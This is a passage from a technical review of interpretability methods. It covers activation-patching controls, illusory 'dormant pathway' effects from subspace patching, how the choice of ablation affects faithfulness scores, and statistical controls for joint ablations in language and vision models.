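The evidence for pairs of blocks was weaker. Kousar and Zia re-tested the four pairs with the strongest interactions, which ranged from 0.49 to 2.16 points. When each block had a different shuffle, the control interactions were close to zero, so all four pairs seemed to depend on content. When the blocks shared a shuffle, the controls reproduced most of the effect, and only one pair still did significantly more damage than its control. The other three interactions are therefore doubtful, which a control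 that ignores the alignment between replacements would not have shown.

The shuffled control matches the size and location of a replacement but not its direction. If the network is especially sensitive to the direction of the real shift, the difference between their effects is attributed to the block's content even when the block carried nothing useful.

### Dormant pathways

A replacement can also create an effect that the component doesn't normally have. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this happens when an experimenter patches only one direction of an activation.

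Suppose an activation has two coordinates. One differs between prompts A and B, but nothing later in the network reads it, so it is disconnected. The other could change the output but is 0 for both prompts, so it is dormant. The activation is (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B. Now patch from A into B along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

1. The projections onto v are 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B, a difference of √2.
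2. Patching adds √2 · v = (1, 1) to B's activation.
3. The result is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

Patching along the diagonal direction moves the dormant coordinate from 0 to 1, and the output changes. The direction therefore seems to carry the difference between the prompts, although the network never uses it for that. Patching the whole activation gives (1, 0), which leaves the dormant coordinate at 0 and the output unchanged.

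Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in an MLP of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They found it with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output as predicted when patched. According to their figures, cited in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching the direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP raised it by 8%.

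Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions should exist in nearly every MLP that lies between two components that pass a feature along the residual stream. An MLP's activations have many directions that its output matrix ignores, and these supply the disconnected part. The same facts could also mean that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel, and that patching one direction separates them. They think it implausible that so many MLPs would contain such pairs. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the effects can still be meaningful, and disputed how common the illusion is in practice.

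Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) tested ways of detecting the problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit activates only when a certain signal exceeds the highest value it reaches on any test prompt, so the units stay inactive in ordinary runs but a patch can activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off and checked whether the patch still produced the expected answer. If it didn't, they attributed the original success to the wrong mechanism.

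Checking whether the patched activation looks unusual worked badly as a way to detect misleading patches. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from normal activations had ROC-AUC scores of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than chance. The misleading patches often looked more normal than the genuine ones, perhaps because a small change was enough to trigger a hidden pathway.

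Liu and Chen got better results by looking further downstream. They forced every later MLP neuron back into the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. More elaborate versions helped in some models but not in others, so the problem of unusual combinations remains unsolved.

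The study also gives some evidence for the view that the problem is uncommon with standard patching methods. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of these methods' successes relied on neurons outside their usual range. When Liu and Chen forced the search away from the most obvious directions, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B relied on such neurons. The check, however, detected at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that stayed within range, so it can't rule out hidden pathways of that kind.

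Searching for an intervention increases the danger. On the pronoun task, when directions were trained with easily visible kinds of planted pathways present, 81% to 100% of the directions' successes came mainly through those pathways. A high success rate after such a search is therefore weak evidence about what the network normally does. A simple check is to compare the result with a patch of the whole component, though whole components can also contain signals that cancel.

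### Faithfulness scores depend on the method

Researchers usually score a circuit by blocking everything outside it. Because this joint block is so large, the choice of replacement value should matter a great deal, and Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that it does. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used the same combination of settings. For the indirect-object circuit, resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and blocking at every word gave lower scores than blocking only at the words the circuit specifies. Depending on these choices, the same circuit could score below 0% or above 100%.

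The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average about 288%. In the real data, a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

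Some of the disagreement occurs because the replacement value partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues studied a transformer compiled from a program that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact and zeroing destroys it, so the edge is part of the circuit only under zeroing. Three search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuit with the same kind of blocking that the searches used.

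In later studies, some results depended on the replacement value and others did not. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In one 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a set of heads preserved performance well when the researchers zeroed all the others, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. High faithfulness may therefore mean that other heads can do the same work, or that zeroing the rest removed interference.

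*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), by contrast, found that the replacement value made no difference. It studied heads that add an extra 1 to a sum after the model has seen examples of off-by-one addition. Under zero ablation, mean ablation and a replacement specific to each example, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. This is unusually strong evidence that the heads add the extra 1, because a model that was merely disrupted would be unlikely to do ordinary addition perfectly.

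*Conditional Co-Ablation* also tested its ranking of backup heads with different replacement values. Its ROC-AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 under zero, mean, resampled and random Gaussian replacements, compared with 0.603 to 0.753 for rankings by single blocks. The stable ranking makes it less likely that the method picks out heads that merely react to zeros, though the sizes of the effects could still vary with the replacement value.

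### Controls for a joint block

A joint block should be compared with random sets of the same size, because replacing many activations can damage a network regardless of the information they carry. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets containing the same number of edges, and every circuit outperformed all its random sets. The sets should also match in depth, as Huang's did, since some layers are more fragile than others. Where possible, the shifts should match in size and alignment. The comparison also needs more than one random draw. For one block in Swin-T, the estimated content effect was 1.65 points with a single shuffle but averaged 0.32 over ten shuffles.

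A second replacement value helps separate deletion from spoofing. Zeroing and resampling both remove information about the current input, but they introduce different errors, so an effect that appears under both is less likely to come from either error. Different results under the two can be a sign of a dormant backup. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) includes this check in its design by testing fixed sets of heads under removal and under patching in both directions.

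The measure needs room to move in both directions because an interaction compares several drops. Suppose a model has 90% accuracy and blocking either of two channels lowers it by 60 points. The joint drop can't exceed 90 points, so the interaction can't be higher than −30, even if the channels are partly equivalent. A ceiling can make the interaction too high, since each block alone may reduce the model's confidence without changing its answers, while both together change them. Logit difference and log-probability avoid these limits, although they can have other problems.

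Researchers usually choose a set after testing many, so they should measure its effect on held-out inputs that were not used to choose it. If none of GPT-2 small's 10,296 pairs of heads interacted, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about 515 of them. The largest measured effects are also likely to be overestimates, because they rank highest partly by chance. As a related control, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* repeats the whole selection procedure on data with labels exchanged within pairs, which shows how large an effect the search would find by chance.
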